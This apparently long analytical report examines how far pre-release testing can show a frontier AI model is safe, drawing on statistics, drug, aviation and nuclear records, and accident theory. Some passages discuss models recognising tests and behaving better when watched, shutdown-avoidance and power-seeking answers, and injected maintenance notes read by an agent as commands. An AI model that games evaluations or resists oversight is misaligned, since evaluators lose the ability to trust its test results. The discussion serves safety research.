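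Holding a model back has unknown dangers too. Customers may turn to a less careful company, or keep using an older model with faults the new one would have fixed. The possibility of an unidentified danger is therefore not enough on its own to justify holding a model back. The decision can still be justified if someone can explain why releasing this model in this way is more likely than the alternatives to cause irreversible harm.

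### How to keep such appeals in check

Anyone who appeals to unknown dangers should first explain what is different about the model in question. There might be dangers nobody has listed both in a slightly better version of a model that millions of people have used for a year and in the first model that will run experiments in a biology laboratory without supervision. The laboratory model deserves a larger allowance for such dangers because it has new abilities, new access to the physical world and no record of use.

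Anyone who appeals to unknown dangers should also propose a precaution that could work against them. More tests for listed dangers won't help much. It might help to monitor for intrusions regardless of their cause, release the model gradually, have a quick way to halt it, or leave a margin for error. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test could have drawn a larger exclusion zone in case their calculations were wrong in some way they hadn't thought of. A critic who can't name any precaution except stopping altogether needs a stronger argument, because stopping is a bigger sacrifice.

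Second opinions can reduce the chance of a flaw if they are independent. If each of two assessments has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If half of each one's misses come from blind spots they share, both will miss it at least 5% of the time. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, and that the two criticize each other's work over several rounds. OpenAI's dissenting report resembles this, but its writer may have learned about AI risk from the same papers as the training team.

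Finally, both sides should say in advance what would change the size of the allowance. Surprises are the most obvious candidate. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry sorts risks into those a company had formally recorded and those it had not expected, even if some employee knew about them. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to move its cause from the unexpected group to the recorded one. An AI developer could do the same with every failure it finds, and publish the share whose causes were missing from its threat models. If that share stayed high from one model to the next, the developer should increase its allowance. A falling share would be a reason to reduce the allowance only if staff were still searching as hard and in as many different ways, because a weaker search would also find fewer surprises.

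## How much a clean test record can show

If a developer runs thousands of tests on a model and sees no failures, the result puts an upper bound on how often the model fails, though it doesn't show that the model never fails. As long as the tests resemble real use and the developer's staff would recognise any bad outcome, the bound covers the combined rate of failures from all causes, including those nobody has thought of.

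### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one use. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which value of p would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

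p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the developer would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures.

After 3,000 clean tests, the model might still fail in up to 0.1% of uses. If customers use it 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 100,000 times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million daily uses |
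|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, up to one patient in 500 might still get it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for reactions and how long they followed the patients. The true rate may be far lower than the rule's upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect first discovered after a drug is on sale can make it look more common than it is.

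A clean record is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to respond harmfully to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. If all 520 tests come out clean, the chance that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record lowers that chance only to 44%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds of the higher rate.

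Kaur proposes using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Learning as much about a 0.1% failure rate would take about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary list. But if the team would break 90% of both kinds of model, a failed attempt would not change the odds. These percentages are only illustrative.

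### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem with flight-control computers long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once every ten billion hours or so, which is over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

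They also looked at two ways around the problem. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

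Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Engineers therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, and for very reliable software that takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding standard or give up proving reliability by experiment. An AI developer that relies on several layers of safeguards would have the same difficulty showing that the layers rarely fail together.

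Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. For someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 99% chance of another ten and a 50% chance of another 1,000. For a 50% chance of another billion, we would need to have observed a billion already. Anyone who is confident of that after much less testing must have been confident before the testing, and needs a good reason for that earlier confidence.

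They accepted that evidence other than testing could supply such a reason:

- **A record of similar products.** If a company has used the same method n times and succeeded every time, and we knew nothing about the method at first, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft. It also isn't clear how similar two pieces of software must be for the record to count.
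- **Calculation from the parts.** Engineers can work out a system's reliability from the reliability of its components, but the calculation inherits any mistake in their picture of how the components interact.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches its specification. The proof may contain an error, and the specification may not fit the real world.
- **Small improvements.** A company can change one part at a time and leave each version in service long enough to build up a record, although in complex software a repair may introduce a new fault.

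Combining these justifies more confidence than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain was modest. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

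*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) rejected a common reading of its authors' argument, that nobody can ever establish a failure rate below some fixed number, such as one in 10,000. It said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. It also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers judged the results correctly.

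AI developers are in much the same position. They can run a hundred thousand conversations far more easily than an aircraft maker can run a hundred thousand flights, and a chatbot that gives one bad answer in 10,000 may be acceptable. Testing can establish rates like that, but not the one-in-ten-million yearly chance of catastrophe in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. The four other kinds of evidence are mostly weaker for AI, because nobody can yet calculate a large model's behaviour from its parts or write a complete specification of what it should do, and developers often replace a model within months.

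### Where the assumptions break for AI

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system doesn't change afterwards. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI models.

Test prompts are often variations on each other. Suppose a developer's 3,000 tests consist of 120 requests, each worded in 25 ways. If the model responds to all the wordings of a request in the same way, the developer has effectively run only 120 tests. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, and the number of failures it allows each day from 100,000 to 2.5 million.

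Testers also use different prompts from customers. If a model withstands thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave, it will probably do even better with ordinary requests. But the measured failure rate applies only to the testers' mix of prompts. That mix doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adjusting a request until it works, or an accountant who connects the model to a payroll system nobody tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even with ordinary software, an operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one setting to another.

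A developer can reduce this problem by testing on conversations that resemble real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI does this, under the name deployment simulation, but that the method becomes imprecise for sufficiently rare behaviours. Tests based on past conversations also can't cover uses that people invent later.

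After release, developers keep retraining their models, rewriting the models' standing instructions, adjusting the classifiers that screen answers and adding new tools. Strictly speaking, every change resets the count of clean tests to zero. Most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small change, but we can't use the rule to work out how much. The developer can run the old tests again, but if it used them to guide the change, a clean result is weaker evidence than it was the first time.

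The assumption of independence also fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. All 3,000 clean results could then come from a single decision to be careful whenever it detects a test. Kaur argues that all the tests together would then provide no more evidence about the model than that one decision does. Running 30,000 tests instead would reduce the calculated bound tenfold without providing any more evidence of how the model behaves with customers.

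Finally, a person or a program has to notice each failure. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the bad ones, the upper bound is twice as high, or 0.2% after 3,000 tests. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs. This matters most for unanticipated failures. A grader that checks for dangerous instructions would pass the maintenance notes in the invented hospital case, because the notes are harmless until another AI agent reads them as commands.

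### How likely the next problem is to be new

When testing does turn up problems, the developer can use them to estimate how much it has yet to see. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out a method for this while breaking German codes during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind at

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of problems seen)

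Suppose a developer has recorded 200 problems with a model, and 12 kinds of problem have turned up just once. The chance that the next problem will be of a kind the developer has never seen is about 12/200, or 6%.

To see why this works, we can shuffle the 200 problems and look at the last one. It differs in kind from the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 whose kind occurred once, so its chance of being new is 12 in 200. If the 201st problem arises in the same way as the others, its chance of being new should be about the same. Kinds seen only once suggest that there are others like them that nobody has seen yet.

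This is one of the few methods that give a figure for things nobody has thought of. It would be useful alongside the record of surprises that Collman and colleagues want investigators to keep, because a developer could check after each model whether new kinds of surprise turned up as often as predicted.

The estimate is that 6% of problems, not 6% of conversations, will be of a new kind. It depends on how finely the staff sort the problems, and would be 100% if they treated all 200 as unique and zero if they filed them all under "bad answer". The estimate also gives a spelling mistake and a break-in the same weight, so a low figure is little reassurance if the rare kinds are the dangerous ones.

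Fixing problems also changes the estimate. Suppose the developer fixes the most common kinds, which account for 150 of the 200 problems. There will be fewer problems overall, but a larger share of the rest will be new, roughly 12 in 50, or 24%. A rising share of surprises can therefore be a sign that the developer has fixed the familiar problems.

The estimate can fail when the next model differs greatly from the last. Turing and Good could assume that the next message would resemble the previous ones. Suppose the 200 problems came from a model that only answers questions, and its successor can also send emails and run programs. The successor may delete files or send a customer's data to a stranger. The first model could do neither, so observing it for longer would not have revealed these problems. The 6% estimate applied only to the old model in its old uses. It is probably still roughly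 right after a small update, but it could be far too low for a model with major new abilities, which is the kind critics worry about most.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A clean test would be more informative if it recorded how close the model came to failing, not only whether it failed. A model's answers vary between attempts, so one that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this variation to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

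Jones and colleagues first measure how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and larger samples contain more extreme queries. They found that the highest probability grows with sample size in a regular way, so they fit a line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extend it to larger samples.

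In an invented example of the pattern, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a one-in-100 chance and the most dangerous of 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. A developer that had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but could predict that they would appear as the number of queries grew.

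To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with the results from larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts of the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they give a developer false confidence.

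That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is the difference between expecting one disaster and expecting ten. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than calculating the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, 75% of the forecasts were right about when the most dangerous query would work more than half the time. No test went beyond a thousandfold increase, so extending the line to billions of queries assumes that it stays straight. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which would not hold with adaptive attackers or new uses.

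The method also works for behaviour that nobody requests. Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions, such as "act as a sales assistant" or "act as a medical assistant", and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They could forecast how likely the most troublesome instructions were to make the model choose the bad answer. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

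Researchers have since found ways to measure small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which means producing harmful answers more often than the model would and then correcting the estimate to account for this. It reliably forecast the worst risks in 70% of a set of 7,725 queries from the other 30%, but the set consisted of 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways, so the two parts were probably very alike. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but concentrates on partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

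Outsiders usually can't see a model's internal probabilities, so Eshra and colleagues estimate rare behaviour from answers alone. They keep the prompts with the worst results, look for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, about one in 1,000 prompts generated the original way would do as badly as those left after three rounds. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often prompts made models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and the researchers warn that their figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

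*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adapts the method of Jones and colleagues to AI agents and trains the agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This is promising because a developer may be able to plan around a predictable weakness. However, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

All these forecasts need a rule for which answers count as failures, and the results can depend heavily on that rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate the expected number of failures under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

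A broad definition, such as any unauthorised access to a computer system, would also cover ways of breaking in that the developer had never considered, provided that they sometimes came close to happening in the tests. But someone must still have thought to count unauthorised access. These methods can estimate how often a model will do something that no test has caught it doing, but only if someone has defined that behaviour.

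## What makes a past failure a relevant comparison

A developer's own tests can't show how often its assessments miss a danger that nobody has defined. Both sides of the dispute therefore turn to other fields, where assessors have cleared products for decades and the results are known. A critic might mention the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after managers approved its launch, while a defender might mention the thousands of airliners that land safely every day.

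Each of them has picked a reference class, the set of past cases from which we take a base rate (how often an outcome occurred). Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old customer is to die within ten years. It can look at all 60-year-olds, at those who smoke, or at those who run marathons. A customer who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, but their death rates differ, and the insurer may know of too few people who do both to calculate a separate rate for them.

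Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every leading account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools help someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve the problem for a single case. An insurer with millions of customers can therefore reduce the problem. Predicting failures in release assessments is much closer to the single case, because a handful of companies release only a few frontier models a year.

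We could compare release assessments to drug approval, since both rely on trials before release and monitoring afterwards. A few percent of new drugs later leave the market. We could also compare them to aircraft certification, where fatal design faults are very rare, or to ordinary software releases, almost all of which contain bugs. Releasing a frontier model resembles the first nuclear tests in being new and possibly irreversible, but there were so few of those tests that one miscalculation, such as Castle Bravo's, greatly changes the failure rate. To choose between these comparisons, we need some idea of why assessments fail.

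### Why systems that looked safe have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that any large plant has stuck valves, blown fuses and hidden warning lights, which engineers tolerate because each is harmless alone. But millions of parts allow billions of combinations of small faults, so a billion-to-one combination will eventually occur. Perrow's main example was the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he traced to a blocked filter, closed backup valves and misleading indicator lights.

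Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled one, each event triggers the next so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department won't immediately disrupt the physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants and large aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he didn't count Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents.

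Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* describes their fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and at a Californian power company with a nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology, yet they failed far less often than organisation theory predicted. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, such groups drew interest partly because they could not learn by trial and error, since they might not survive their first error.

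Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that both schools use narrow definitions and confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified. In the invented hospital case, an AI agent that always obeyed the maintenance notes would be perfectly reliable but very dangerous.

Downer describes another kind of accident, which he calls epistemic, that happens because engineers had good reasons to believe something false. In 1988 a large section of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, without causing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and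 badly bonded, and it flew in warm, salty air.

Boeing's engineers counted pressurisations because, under their theory of metal fatigue, these were the main cause of wear. They could not test every mixture of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so they needed a theory to decide what to leave out. The theory was wrong about the aircraft, and the test could not reveal the mistake because they had used the same theory to design it.

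Downer attributes much of aviation's safety to long experience of flying designs that change slowly. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, partly because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails, much of which came from crashes. He goes further in his later book, *Rational Accidents*, arguing that we should not expect tests and models alone to deliver the near-perfect reliability we demand of the most dangerous technologies. Butler and Finelli's calculations for flight software support a similar conclusion.

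### What these theories predict for AI models

Perrow claimed that accidents in certain systems are unavoidable, and the Berkeley group found organisations where accidents are rare. Both can be true. A clean record doesn't settle whether accidents are unavoidable, because by the rule of three, fifty years without an accident at one plant are compatible with a 6% chance of one each year. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether to improve the organisation or avoid building the system.

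Perrow and Downer disagree more sharply about learning. A particular normal accident will probably never happen again, so investigators learn little from it except that such systems fail. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone corrects the false belief behind it, because other products that depend on that belief share the flaw. The two also disagree about novelty. Perrow thought exotic new materials had helped make aircraft safer, whereas Downer treats a new material as a risk because engineers have little experience of how it fails.

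Perrow's theory applies better to some uses of a model than to others. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and thinks about the answer before acting has time to catch a mistake. Thousands of agents that act on each other's output within seconds form a complex, tightly coupled system, the kind in which the theory predicts accidents. Better tests of each agent would not help much, but slowing the agents down or separating them might.

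If Downer is right, the assumptions behind a developer's tests are most likely to fail when the developer changes something fundamental, such as how it trains a model or what the model can control. The failure should recur, since every copy of a model has the same weights. Developers could learn a lot from it, but aircraft makers worked with aluminium for decades, while AI developers replace models within months and may apply the lesson to a different design.

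The Berkeley research is the most encouraging for developers, although they don't yet resemble the organisations it covered. Air traffic controllers do much the same job every day with equipment they know well. Iterative deployment relies on trial and error, which is too dangerous on an aircraft carrier. The research also implies that the same model could be safer at one company than at another, in which case tests of the model alone would be a poor guide to its safety.

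Downer's account is the most useful of the three for judging release assessments. It explains how a test can go wrong even when people carry it out properly, and it identifies novelty as what to look for. Its weakness, as Downer admits, is that nobody has a good measure of novelty.

### Questions to ask of any comparison

Before applying another industry's record to AI, we should ask how closely its assessments resemble those of frontier models. The table compares the two on the properties that matter most.

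| Question | New drug | New airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new is the design? | A new molecule, often related to older ones | Usually a modest change from earlier aircraft | Often new abilities and training methods |
| Do tests resemble use? | Partly: real patients, but few and for a short time | Partly: tests can't reproduce decades of wear | Partly: customers bring new tasks and tools |
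| Who pays the assessor? | The public, and companies through fees | The public, though the maker's staff do many checks | Mostly the developer |
| How fast do errors show? | Often after years | After anything from one flight to decades | After anything from seconds to years |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | Only if it has not published the weights |
| Can it react to the test? | No | No | Yes |

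Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of the new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 had left the market by October 2013. Three were anti-inflammatories and three came from a single family of antibiotics. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a product's failure may be most informative about closely related products. The best comparison for a new AI model may therefore be the same developer's previous model, unless the new one has major new abilities.

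Lexchin also explains why regulators know little about a drug's safety when they approve it. Many trials are short and involve relatively few patients, who vary less than the people who will eventually take the drug. AI developers face a similar gap between their test prompts and how customers use their models.

Canadian evidence on whether industry fees weaken drug regulation is inconclusive. Drug companies have covered part of the regulator's costs since 1994, and critics say this made it favour speed over safety. The share of approved drugs later withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% across four five-year approval periods, but each period had only five to seven withdrawals, too few to reveal a modest change. AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest than a regulator that charges fees.

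Half of the withdrawn drugs had been approved for more than 1,271 days, about three and a half years, when they were withdrawn. One was withdrawn after 231 days and another after 21 years. If a model did harm as slowly as the typical drug on this list, its developer might well have retired it before anyone noticed, and its record would show no harm. Withdrawal also comes too late for those already harmed. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in the year before it left the market.

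Comparisons are weakest on the last question. A drug can't recognise a trial and behave better during it. Volkswagen deliberately built such behaviour into its cars, using software that recognised emissions tests, but a model may acquire it without anyone intending that.

A past case can be useful without matching on every question. If assessors made serious mistakes about a familiar product that they could test realistically, developers should expect to make some about a less familiar one. But a failure with a product that was newer or harder to test than an AI model would be much weaker evidence against a developer's assessment.

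### Why famous disasters can't supply a rate

Suppose a critic lists ten disasters that followed a favourable assessment. The list doesn't show how often assessments fail, because it leaves out the products that were cleared and caused no trouble. Ten disasters would be alarming if assessors had cleared a hundred products, but a remarkably good record if they had cleared a million.

Studying only disasters can also mislead us about causes. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner found that people had ignored warnings before the disasters he investigated. Downer replies that many such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because systems that work well are full of similar oddities. If ignored warnings precede 90% of disasters but also 90% of uneventful years, they don't help anyone predict a disaster.

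Success stories have the same flaw. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with excellent records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits but suffered accidents.

A single case can still show how an assessment goes wrong, and it is enough to refute the claim that careful assessors never miss anything. To estimate how often assessors miss something, we need to follow every product in some population, including those where nothing went wrong.

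### What happened to whole populations of drugs

Drug regulators keep unusually complete records. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes research by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or an official safety communication. Only three drugs were withdrawn.

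Other researchers have counted different groups of drugs in different ways. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* covers cancer drugs that act on particular molecules, and *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers treatments for rare diseases.

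| Drugs and approval dates | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, US, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal | 1.4% |
| The same 222 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| 528 new drugs, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% |
| 52 cancer drugs with early approval, US, 2011–2020 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3.8% |
| The same 52 | Any new safety action, including ordinary warnings | 69% |
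| Drugs for rare diseases, US, 1999–2018 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 0% |
| The same drugs | Any safety-related change | 69% |
| 37 targeted cancer drugs, US, 1997–2013 | Any new warning | 95% |

Someone could honestly report that drug approval almost never fails or that it almost always does, depending on which row they choose. AI developers could similarly count only the models they withdraw as failures, or also count those that need a new safeguard after release, or count every model whose system card they have to correct.

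The rate also depends on whose records are used. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares four national regulators' safety communications about the same 185 drugs. The French regulator issued them for 50 of the drugs, and the Spanish regulator for only 21. Anyone who relied on the Spanish record would think that new drugs caused safety problems less than half as often as the French record suggests.

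Closer monitoring can make a product's safety record look worse. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose follow-up studies had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. More thorough monitoring may have revealed more problems, but the FDA may also have required these analyses for drugs it was already worried about. Likewise, a developer that publishes many incidents could have worse models or better monitoring.

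How long a failure takes to appear also matters. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years, and that only half of new boxed warnings come in the first seven years. A count of AI failures made a few months after release could miss most of those that are slow to appear.

Most of these events were not false clearances. When a regulator adds a warning, it usually still considers the drug worth selling and is telling doctors to use it differently. Downing said his study could not show whether regulators were finding the right number of problems. A withdrawal is closer to a false clearance, though not identical, since regulators withdrew two of the 22 Canadian drugs because their benefits were too small and another because of how its trials were conducted.

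The rates also don't show how often a problem was unanticipated. Seven of the Canadian withdrawals involved the heart or circulation and six involved liver damage, both familiar dangers to drug assessors. The particular mechanisms may still have surprised them, but the record mostly supports the weaker claim that assessments miss problems, not that they miss whole kinds of harm nobody had listed.

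### Predicted and observed reactor meltdowns

Nuclear engineers have gone further than drug regulators and calculated the chance of failure in advance. They estimate how often each pump, valve or power supply will fail, work out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core, and add up the probabilities. *Nuclear Safety* recounts that the Rasmussen report, an influential American study from the 1970s, put the rate of core meltdowns at about one per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 40 years across 500 reactors. That was higher than many people had assumed.

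Experience looks much worse than Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. At Rasmussen's rate, we would expect fewer than one (14,400/20,000 = 0.72). If every reactor had that rate and meltdowns were independent, the chance of 11 or more would be about one in three billion. Later calculations typically give rates between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years. Even at one per 10,000, the chance would be about one in 2.7 million.

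But the comparison depends on which reactors we include. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), written for the American nuclear regulator, records that one of its commissioners considered this kind of argument oversimplified. The world total includes early prototypes, Soviet designs and modern commercial plants, while Rasmussen studied American commercial reactors. At his rate, a hundred reactors running for 40 years, roughly the experience of the American commercial fleet, would have an 18% chance of at least one meltdown. That fleet had one, at Three Mile Island. So his prediction looks far too optimistic for reactors worldwide, but only slightly optimistic for the American ones.

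The count also depends on what we treat as one failure. Three reactors melted at Fukushima in 2011 after a single tsunami. If we treat them as one accident, the total falls from 11 to 9, or one per 1,600 reactor-years. Including all costly nuclear accidents would make the total much larger. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by their cost in dollars and finds more than three times as many as studies that use only the official international scale.

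Siu and colleagues also report that, after Fukushima, critics faulted the risk calculations for not predicting the sequence of events there. The commissioner thought these critics misunderstood what such models are for. But their complaint is the more relevant one for AI, because it concerns what a list of dangers leaves out.

Makers of newer reactors claim far lower rates. In *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes one manufacturer's figure of one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 9,600 years with 500 reactors. The past record is a good reason to distrust any very small risk estimate that comes only from calculation, though it doesn't refute this one, since the designs are new.

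### Whether AI is too different from other products

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (February 2023) argued against treating AI like a product that a company builds, tests and then either fixes or sells. His main objections were that nobody can yet reliably predict from tests how a finished model will behave in use, and that an advanced model can do serious harm before its release.

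As evidence for the first objection, he cites an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria with simulated organisms that copy themselves and evolve. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving a faster copying rate. After each mutation, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. They were far simpler than a language model and had no understanding of what Ofria was doing.

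The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, has since confirmed Korzekwa's second objection. He adds that almost all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and that the stakes are higher than product regulators normally face.

These are strong reasons not to rely on a check just before release, though Korzekwa allows that such checks may be useful alongside other measures. They give us less reason to ignore the record of other products. Drug trials can also harm people before a drug goes on sale, and regulators responded by controlling the trials as well as the sales. If a model can react to its test, its assessors have a harder job than drug regulators do. The drug record is still relevant in that case, but it may make release assessments look more reliable than they are.

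Some differences favour AI. Unlike drug makers, AI developers can repeat tests cheaply, inspect a model's internal workings and change a hosted model for every customer at once. Nobody knows how far these advantages offset the disadvantages, so the few percent of drugs that leave the market are only a rough starting point for estimating how often developers will regret clearing a model. That figure doesn't indicate how much harm a wrongly cleared model would do.

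Anyone who rejects all comparisons between AI and other products has to do so consistently. A critic who thinks AI is too unusual for the safety record of airliners to count in its favour can't cite the Challenger disaster against it.

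## Six safety assessments that failed in other industries

Official inquiries often show what went wrong inside an assessment, which a failure rate doesn't. Investigators can read the test reports, the emails and the memos that nobody acted on. In each of the six cases below, an organisation had judged something safe enough to fly or to run, and investigators later worked out how it had reached that judgement and who had doubted it. These cases can't give a failure rate, but they can show whether the assessors failed because nobody had thought of the danger or for some other reason.

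### Aloha Airlines Flight 243 (1988)

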